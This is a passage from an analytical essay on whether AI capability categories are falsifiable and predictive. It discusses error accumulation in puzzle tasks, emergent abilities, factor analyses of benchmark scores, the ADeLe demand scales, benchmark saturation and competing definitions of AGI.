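Both sides had mostly overlooked a simpler explanation, that small random errors add up over many moves. A system could have a correct procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi but get each move wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution would be 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and about 1 in 29,000 for ten. With ten disks, its first mistake would come at around move 100 on average, which matches what Apple's researchers found. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't help, because the system would still have to make all 255 moves for eight disks. Picking the most likely token wouldn't necessarily help either, since that token can be wrong.

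This version is too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, and a constant error rate gives no reason to expect that. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit their data badly and developed a better account. They assume that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the text, makes small errors that build up over a long task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy a on a task of length c then depends on a noise rate r and on the number q of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, their formula becomes

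a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, this gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The curve is nearly flat and then drops quickly, although nothing about the system changes where it drops.

The formula was tested on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the disks were labeled in random order so that a model couldn't recite a memorized solution, and the model was given a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the formula. But the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for it, and a different assumption about how the errors combine fit about as well.

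Raju and Netrapalli's response to a failure is more persuasive. The formula was completely wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They blamed their assumption that a model uses the same method at every length, and guessed that this one was switching methods. When they made it follow one set procedure, the formula fit. They also reasoned that if stray attention causes the errors, labeling each digit with its place should reduce them. They had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash treat numbers as polynomials, which attaches a power of x to each digit. It then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Lakatos would have called both steps progressive. Lawsen's complaint about the impossible puzzles was right and easy to confirm, but the explanation based on length failed its test.

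Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning. They have a good case if reasoning means knowing what the next step should be. But if it means carrying out the steps reliably, a build-up of small errors is one way of failing to reason, and Apple's researchers could accept all of these results. To separate the two abilities, *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for the puzzle and asks the model to write both its next move and the resulting position. This makes it possible to tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

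### What newer models do

Stronger models fail at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, solved about 80% of the puzzles and could handle most kinds up to the fifth or sixth level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds.

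Utsho and colleagues conclude that current models rely on brittle shortcuts. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if models reason and abruptly if they match patterns, and they found abrupt declines. But they also note that when each step has a fixed chance of being right, success drops sharply on long puzzles. A system that follows the correct method with occasional slips would therefore also decline abruptly, so the result can't distinguish the two hypotheses. In addition, they describe their fifth level as "beyond typical LRM [large reasoning model] capacity", so they designed it expecting typical models to fail.

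Four of the six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, failed the Sudoku task even at the easiest level. That might be a real weakness, but the models had to return the grid in a strict format, and any deviation counted as a failure. Before drawing conclusions about reasoning, someone should test the auxiliary assumption that a rejected grid was solved incorrectly by checking how many of the rejected grids were correct.

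Accuracy still declines with length in frontier models that work without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model received the correct earlier terms and enough data to find the next one, but it first had to cancel out the effect of all the earlier terms. Accuracy collapsed as these terms accumulated, though later for frontier models than for small ones. It did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

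Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. That choice is sensible for studying what a model does unaided, but it limits what a failure can refute. Their experiment didn't test the claim that an AI system with a code interpreter can solve such puzzles. A model may also do remarkable work despite this weakness. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite a reported solution by OpenAI to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, as a sign that models have some capacity to reason beyond their training data.

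Newer models can't refute the claim that every model collapses beyond some level of complexity, because the claim doesn't specify the level. If a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, a defender can argue that the collapse comes at 20, and any finite machine or person will fail at some size. Newer models could refute a more specific prediction, such as "No model will solve ten disks without tools before 2028."

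### Emergent abilities

An earlier dispute was about the metric. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, in which accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. The category attracted attention partly because it implied that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

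In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rules had produced most of these jumps. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and the scorer accepts only a perfect match. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its score rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The score seems to take off, while the underlying improvement is even. (The same arithmetic makes accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi seem to collapse.)

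Schaeffer and colleagues derived new predictions from this explanation and tested them. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test items, they could also see that the smaller models did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two metrics, one of which was exact match. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing suitable metrics. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match could hide gradual progress, but they hadn't tested the idea this thoroughly.

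This removed much of the evidence for the category but did not show that abilities never appear suddenly. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, even when measured with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues proposed a new definition of emergence based on loss. By Popper's rule, this creates a new claim that needs its own tests. If loss is what matters, models of different sizes with the same loss should perform about equally well, and in the team's experiments they did.

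Smoother metrics also did not solve the practical problem. A customer usually needs every digit of a number to be right, so a sudden rise in exact matches can matter a great deal even if nothing changed suddenly inside the model. In 2024 Schaeffer and other colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to predict, partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed.

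### "It was badly prompted" and "that is not real reasoning"

When a model fails a test, optimists often say the testers prompted it badly. Poor elicitation is common, so this is often worth checking. But it is an evasion if nobody supplies a better prompt, or if someone finds a prompt that works on the failed items and never tries it on others. OpenAI avoided this after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 by naming the harness settings it blamed and rerunning the public games with them changed. The model still missed most of the points, so the harness explained only part of the failure.

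When a model succeeds, skeptics often say it didn't use real reasoning. This claim can be testable too. A skeptic who suspects that a model has memorized the Tower of Hanoi can relabel the disks, as Raju and Netrapalli did, and predict that the model will fail. But if the model succeeds and the skeptic only repeats that real reasoning is something else, the skeptic has changed the meaning of "reasoning" to avoid a refutation.

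Apple's paper contains a milder example. Shojaee and colleagues found that models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had seen few of them in training. They may be right, but unless someone measures how familiar each puzzle is, the explanation fits any result, because any success can be attributed to familiarity and any failure to the lack of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs counts against the explanation, unless one assumes that this puzzle was familiar. A fair test would be to count how often each puzzle appears in an open model's training data and use the counts to predict the model's scores before running it.

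## Evidence on whether capability categories predict

When we call a model a good reasoner, we predict that models' scores on different reasoning tests will correlate, and that these scores will provide information that scores on other tests don't. Researchers can check such predictions using the scores of hundreds or thousands of models. Some have looked for distinct abilities that could explain the scores, and others have used capability categories to predict held-out results.

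### How many capabilities the scores contain

Factor analysis explains the correlations among a set of tests with a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a model's standings on the factors, plus an error specific to the test. The weights are called loadings. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then A and B should correlate at 0.72, and C and D at 0.42. If C and D are both planning tests and actually correlate at 0.70, while the other correlations stay as predicted, no single factor can account for the results, and a statistician would add another factor that C and D share. Psychologists call a dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests a general factor.

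Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, which left 591 models with scores on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. As Ryan Kearns recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and expected the scores to divide in the same way. No such arrangement fit the data acceptably. The data instead fit a general factor that loaded on every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus a factor that combined reading and writing with specialized knowledge.

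This counts against Freiesleben's later proposal to use the human categories as a starting point for language models. It isn't conclusive, because Ilić and Gignac used the tests' descriptions to decide which ability each one measured, and a test may not require the ability it is described as measuring.

A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They named them reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. By psychologists' usual standards the three-factor model fit poorly, which is unsurprising with so few models. The names are also open to question. The "reasoning" factor loaded on mathematics problems, as one would expect, but also on BBQ, the test of social bias whose accuracy scores track reasoning scores. Aviya Maimon and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), analyzed 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They kept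 eight factors, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?*

These counts differ partly because researchers use different rules to decide which factors to keep. Every candidate factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the total variation it accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation in a single test. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Horn's parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random numbers in a table of the same size would normally produce. Other criteria keep a factor if it improves the statistical fit enough to justify the added complexity. When Zhu applied all three kinds of rule to the same scores on twelve benchmarks, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis kept one factor, while a fit-based criterion kept four. Kaiser's rule also becomes more lenient as researchers add tests, because an eigenvalue of 1 is 8.3%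 of the variation among twelve tests but only 2.3% among the 44 that Maimon and colleagues used.

The factors a study finds also depend on its choice of models and tests. The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative to factor analysis, points out that factor analysis detects only differences between models. If every model in a sample can parse English grammar, that ability produces no factor, even though all the tests depend on it. An ability that no model has produces no factor either. Since developers release better models every few months, a factor can appear or disappear from one study to the next.

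Models can have only one to three capabilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, though the ADeLe Team find these claims inconsistent. Suppose all models are good at algebra and bad at reading clocks, and the better models are somewhat better at both. One factor will then describe the differences among the models, even though all of them are jagged.

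It is unclear what evidence would falsify the claim that language models have eight capabilities until its author specifies the models, the tests and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Once these are fixed, a new sample could refute the claim.

### The general factor and model size

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size, a problem that psychologists who study people have never had to consider. He collected the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Model size alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor.

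In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size can influence several capabilities, which then influence scores along an S-shaped curve. The two largest factors in this model account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, so neither dominates. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and that including size revealed this. But his own results suggest that the curve broke up the dominant factor and that the correction for size contributed little. When he used the curve but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%.

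When Kearns removed the effect of model size from each score, the average correlation between groups of problems fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is substantial, so size can't be the only thing the tests share. Even a very close relation to size would not rule out the general factor being a capability, because making a model larger may be what gives it a general ability, just as more hours of training make a runner faster.

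If the capability estimates only reflected model size, they should predict scores no better than size does. Kearns hid one group of problems and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 groups. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden group to learn how they related to those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. He repeated this for each group. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model and 3.561 for size alone. It was 1.473 for a rival method based on principal components, which resembles factor analysis but does not account for errors specific to one test.

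Both methods predicted better than model size did on all 19 groups, which is good evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than size. The evidence that Kearns's model is better than its rival is weak. It predicted better on 12 of the 19 groups, but a fair coin flipped 19 times would land heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from one group of problems, which tested the order of events in time.

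### Is "economic capability" a category of its own?

Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps. They deserve a separate category if they measure something that academic tests miss. Zhu tested whether they do, using a July 6, 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot contained 548 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, and the main analysis used the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

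Four of the benchmarks were economic. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests them on command-line tasks, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with simulated customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses before the analysis, one of which, about release dates, had two parts.

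| Hypothesis | Threshold set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Met |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of its variation, more than for any other factor | 50.5%, the highest of the three | Met |
| Removing the effect of date shrinks the dominant factor | Its share falls by at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points | Not met |
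| Economic benchmarks form their own factor once the effect of date is removed | Parallel analysis keeps a factor that loads at least 0.40 on all four and is their strongest | Only one factor kept, so no separate one | Not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Met |

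The fall of 14.9 points was just short of the threshold, and Zhu reported it as a failure without moving the threshold. But the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall and with one twice as large as predicted. The threshold also had a weak basis, because Zhu chose it in the mistaken belief that Kearns's correction for size cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%.

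The verdict also depends on what counts as a model. Zhu's plan called for one row per model, but the main analysis kept different effort settings of the same model as separate rows, which Zhu considered more conservative. With one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points, and the hypothesis would have passed. People usually worry that researchers will depart from a plan to turn a failure into a success. Here the departure did the reverse, but it still shows how much a verdict can hang on a choice that has nothing to do with what models can do. (File records indicate that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than a public registry's timestamp.)

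The hypothesis that economic benchmarks form their own factor failed more clearly. Zhu then forced the analysis to produce three factors, a number that neither parallel analysis nor Kaiser's rule supported. All four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of these factors, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. However, a coding benchmark that Zhu had classed as scientific also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge at 0.69, so "economic" would be a poor name for the factor.

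For the prediction test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One set of predictions used the average of the eleven scores as a single index, and another used three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors for every round of testing so that the models being predicted could not influence them. The index explained 77% of the variance in economic scores, and the three factors raised this to 81%. Squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where a benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth, τ²-Bench.

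Those figures come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs. A similar linear method gave a gain of 0.036. With two decision-tree methods, three factors did worse than the single index on all four economic benchmarks, by averages of 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were less accurate to begin with, and 96 rows is little data for them, so the linear results deserve more weight, although the plan did not specify which method would count.

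### What it means that the tests disagree

Psychologists accept both of Zhu's approaches as ways to validate a test, but one counted against the economic benchmarks and the other supported them. Zhu treats this disagreement as the main finding and attributes it partly to sample size. With only 96 rows, a factor must be large to be distinguished from chance, while a small gain in prediction can still be detectable.

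Sample size can't be the whole explanation. Before any adjustment for date, the second factor had an eigenvalue of 0.91, while random data of the same size would reach 1.57. With more models, the random-data level would fall toward 1, which is still above 0.91. The better explanation is that parallel analysis tests whether the benchmarks share a further dimension large enough to keep, while the prediction test checks whether a single average leaves out anything useful.

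Defenders of "economic capability" can cite whichever test it passes, but that does not show the category is unfalsifiable, because the prediction test hardly put it at risk. Three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, more than for the economic ones. The result therefore counts against the claim that one index captures everything worth knowing about a model, but gives no special support to an economic ability.

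A sharper test would use a prediction that follows only if such an ability exists. For example, economic benchmarks should predict one another better than an equal number of academic benchmarks predict them, even among models released at the same time. Zhu kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors but did not make this comparison. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid say which test it passed, and naming the test before running it would be better still.

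The disagreement matters less to an instrumentalist than to a realist. An instrumentalist can accept that three factors are useful with ridge regression and useless with decision trees, since the value of a tool depends on how people use it. For a realist, the number of abilities a model has can't depend on the forecasting method, so realists need evidence that holds across methods, which Zhu's data don't provide.

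### Rating tasks by what they demand

The ADeLe ("AI evaluation with demand levels") Team's method starts with categories, whereas factor analysis derives them from scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge, or how difficult some other feature makes it.

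Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". One of the researchers' examples is a well-known story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with people's. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

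The simplest predictions come from comparing a model's ability levels with the levels a question demands. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because it has only level 2 on the second ability, where the question demands level 4. This prediction is easier to falsify than "the model can't reason", because it specifies which questions the model will fail and why.

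For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method. For each model, they trained a program to estimate the probability of success from a question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested the program on questions it had not seen and scored its forecasts by AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared the results with those of two programs that work from a question's text. One is a language model trained to forecast success, and the other is a simpler program that uses numerical representations of the words.

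| What the program had not seen | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The categories would have failed this test if they had predicted no better than the text alone. On average, they did not beat the trained language model for familiar kinds of question, but they did for unfamiliar ones, where a customer most needs a forecast. A model's average accuracy can't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, because it gives every question the same chance of success, so it scores 0.5. The demand levels therefore meet an instrumentalist's standard for a category.

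The advantage of demand levels over the trained language model almost disappears for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. On unseen benchmarks, demand levels scored 0.710 for o1 and the trained language model scored 0.704. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, the scores were 0.826 and 0.740. The other reasoning models in the study were also harder to predict on unseen benchmarks than the larger non-reasoning models. Since the leading models of 2026 are far stronger than o1, these results are weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work for them.

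Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their data. They expect that filling those gaps would bring accuracy back to its level on familiar tasks. This is a new prediction that could fail, so their explanation isn't an ad hoc rescue, but it still needs to be tested.

The forecasts also provide only modest support for these 18 categories. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings alone gave comparable accuracy. Three of their ratings, which account for an important part of the predictive power, describe features of a question rather than abilities: how unusual it is, how much work it bundles together, and how hard it is to guess. The ADeLe Team later wrote that the initial choice of categories "is not that relevant" as long as researchers build predictive models and select the dimensions that matter. This makes the method more useful, but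 it weakens any claim that the 18 scales correspond to distinct things inside a language model.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check benchmarks' labels. A civil service exam that was supposed to measure logical reasoning also demanded considerable knowledge and comprehension, so a low score might not reflect weak logical reasoning. The questions in some tests of reasoning about time demanded such similar levels of reasoning that they could hardly separate good reasoners from mediocre ones. The ADeLe Team found that nine of 14 benchmarks had no overlap between the abilities they were supposed to measure and those they did measure. That count depends on the rubrics and on how wide a range of demands a benchmark must cover, and a critic could reasonably dispute either.

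Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the research as resolving the debate over whether AI can reason. On this account, AI can reason up to a point, and people disagreed because their tests required different levels of the same abilities. A claim that specifies a level, such as "this model solves half of all level-4 logic questions", is easier to refute than a yes-or-no label. But some of the debate is about how a model reaches its answers, and predicting which answers will be right doesn't settle that.

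### When scores reach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. According to a 2026 study by Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues, which Zhu cites, nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, along with the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score and the perfect ExploitBench score.

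Saturation can refute a prediction that models would never do well on the benchmark, but it also makes the benchmark less useful for further predictions. If every current model scores above 80% on the 500 planning problems, all of them are "planners", and the label no longer helps a delivery firm choose among them. The scores themselves are not much more help. If one system gets 490 problems right and another 495, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, too small to show that either system is more accurate on such problems in general.

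A small difference in accuracy near the ceiling can still matter in practice, because errors add up over a long job. If the systems' true accuracies are 98% and 99%, the first will finish a job of 100 independent steps without an error 13% of the time and the second 37% of the time, yet the two would be hard to tell apart on the benchmark.

Saturation also affects factor analysis, because when all models get nearly the same score on a test, there is almost no variation to correlate with other tests. If every model had learned to plan, a "planning" factor could disappear from the results, and a reader might wrongly infer that planning had never been a separate ability.

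The ADeLe scales have no fixed maximum in principle, because a rubric can have more levels, but in practice they depend on hard enough questions. Version 1.0 has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models in the study often answered those correctly. Zhou and colleagues estimated the level at which success would fall to one half by fitting a curve that assumed a success rate of zero at level 20, and they gave that assumption half the total weight. Estimates of ability above level 5 therefore rest partly on this assumption rather than on observed failures. The researchers have proposed extending the scales to level 10.

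### Equal on the index, unequal at work

A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single number, so the saturation of any one benchmark affects it less. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, an early version of which put 179 models on a common scale using 38 benchmarks. The ADeLe Team object that the scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, and that a single number predicts less than a profile of many abilities.

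The index can hide differences even among benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A firm that bought the "more capable" model to write software would therefore have chosen the one with the lower software engineering score.

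Epoch AI has also compared the index with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmarks may overstate what a model can do in a job. Benchmarks are often designed to measure progress over earlier AI systems rather than against human performance, they are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and models are sometimes trained to do well on them. The researchers instead took tasks from their regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

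The October results agreed with the projection that models with the same index score will do about equally well at research work, but the results for the next versions contradicted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable averaged 82%.

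Judging by Zhu's figures, such a gap should not be surprising. Predictions of an economic benchmark from a single index were typically off by about 0.47 standard deviations. If these errors are independent across models, two models with the same index value will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations on such a benchmark. An index can therefore sort a broad population of models quite well and still be a poor guide to choosing between the top two, which is the choice many customers face.

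None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If "expert-level" means that a model can replace an Epoch researcher on such tasks without a loss of quality, these results refute the label for all six. The results also count against the view that models are useless outside benchmarks, since Fable 5.2 earned most of the available credit and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

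Epoch's tasks come from one organization, and people graded the answers by hand, so another set of tasks could favor a different model, as one already has. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields including law, finance, chip design and biology, developed with 14 specialist firms. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

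Two sets of tasks can rank the best two models differently and still rank most others in the same order, so this reversal alone doesn't show that "real work" is more than one capability, as "economic" performance is. Testing that would require running a few dozen models on both sets of tasks. Anyone who thinks "real work" names one capability could state in advance how closely the two rankings should agree among models released in the same few months.

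## Artificial general intelligence as a test case

AGI raises greater hopes and fears than any other capability category. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both suggested that it had arrived. Several specialists looking at the same model and scores disagreed. Whether any of these claims could be proved wrong depends on what the speaker means by AGI, and at least five definitions have supporters.

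### What each definition rules out

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, DeepMind put the leading language models at a lower level, "Emerging", and treated Competent as the level closest to most people's idea of AGI. A claim that a system is a Competent AGI would be false if the median skilled adult did better on half or more of these tasks. The claim rules out many possible results, but DeepMind's researchers fixed no list of tasks, so a defender can answer a run of failures by naming other tasks that the critic left out.

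The AGI score is more definite. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
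| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI only if it scores 100%, so failing any one of the many listed tasks can refute the claim that a system is one. For instance, a system fails if it can't remember a user's correction and apply it later without a reminder. But they say that the score doesn't directly predict automation, so their definition wouldn't be contradicted if a system scored 100% and no company found a use for it.

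François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than as its performance. ARC Prize follows him, so by its definition a system isn't an AGI if people learn even one skill more efficiently than it does. The result can depend on how efficiency is measured. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than a typical person when measured in moves, but much less efficiently when measured in money. Its cheapest run cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted. One could also count everything a system read beforehand, as Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pioneered the idea of AGI, does in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to devour the entire Internet.

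OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A claim that a system is AGI would therefore be false if people still did most paid work better than it does. Economists could check this one occupation at a time if they agreed on whether "most" refers to hours or wages, but a standard based on wages changes as AI improves. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 of every 100 hours of work, and each hour earns $50. The system covers 60% of the value and counts as AGI. If competition then lowers the price of that work to $20 an hour, it is worth $1,200 and the remaining work $2,000. The system now covers 37.5% of the value and no longer counts, although it is as capable as before. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, makes the general point in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts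 disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Using a fixed list of jobs, weighted by one year's wages, would keep the standard from changing in this way.

The most concrete criterion comes from a 10-to-1 bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus. They drew up ten tasks, ranging from learning a new video game within hours to making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with a deadline at the end of 2027. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of the "G" in AGI. A system that fails three therefore lacks this evidence. The list is less informative about a system that passes, because nobody has said what else it should then be able to do.

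One system can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model with no long-term memory might do most office work better than people and still get no more than 90 points on the AGI score. A model with all ten abilities might match an educated adult at everything and never make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Aguilera Briones compares DeepMind's levels, the AGI score and Chollet's definition and concludes that the three measure different quantities.

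### Adding up the same scores differently

Even people who agree on which abilities matter and how a model scores on each can disagree about whether it is AGI, depending on how they combine the scores. The AGI score is a plain average, so strength in mathematics can make up for a complete lack of memory. Fourati argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that a system with such a gap isn't general, and proposes a measure that penalizes imbalance.

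The measure uses the generalized mean. If sᵢ is a model's score on ability i, as a fraction of the maximum, and there are n abilities, then

M(p) = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average of the ten scores. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

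For GPT-5, the mean is 58% at p = 1 (one percentage point above the published total), 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and nearly zero at p = −0.5. Fourati's overall measure is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Nobody retested either model. If a company had promised to treat any system above 50% as an AGI, GPT-5 would qualify by the plain average but fall well short on Fourati's measure.

The two methods agree at 100%, because only a system with full marks on all ten abilities reaches 100% on either. But the choice of method affects how far away AGI seems and which improvements seem important. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to about 54%.

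That jump depends partly on a number that is arbitrary, since nothing about GPT-5 determines it. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. If he used one in a thousand instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would double to about 31%, and the overall figure would rise by about five points.

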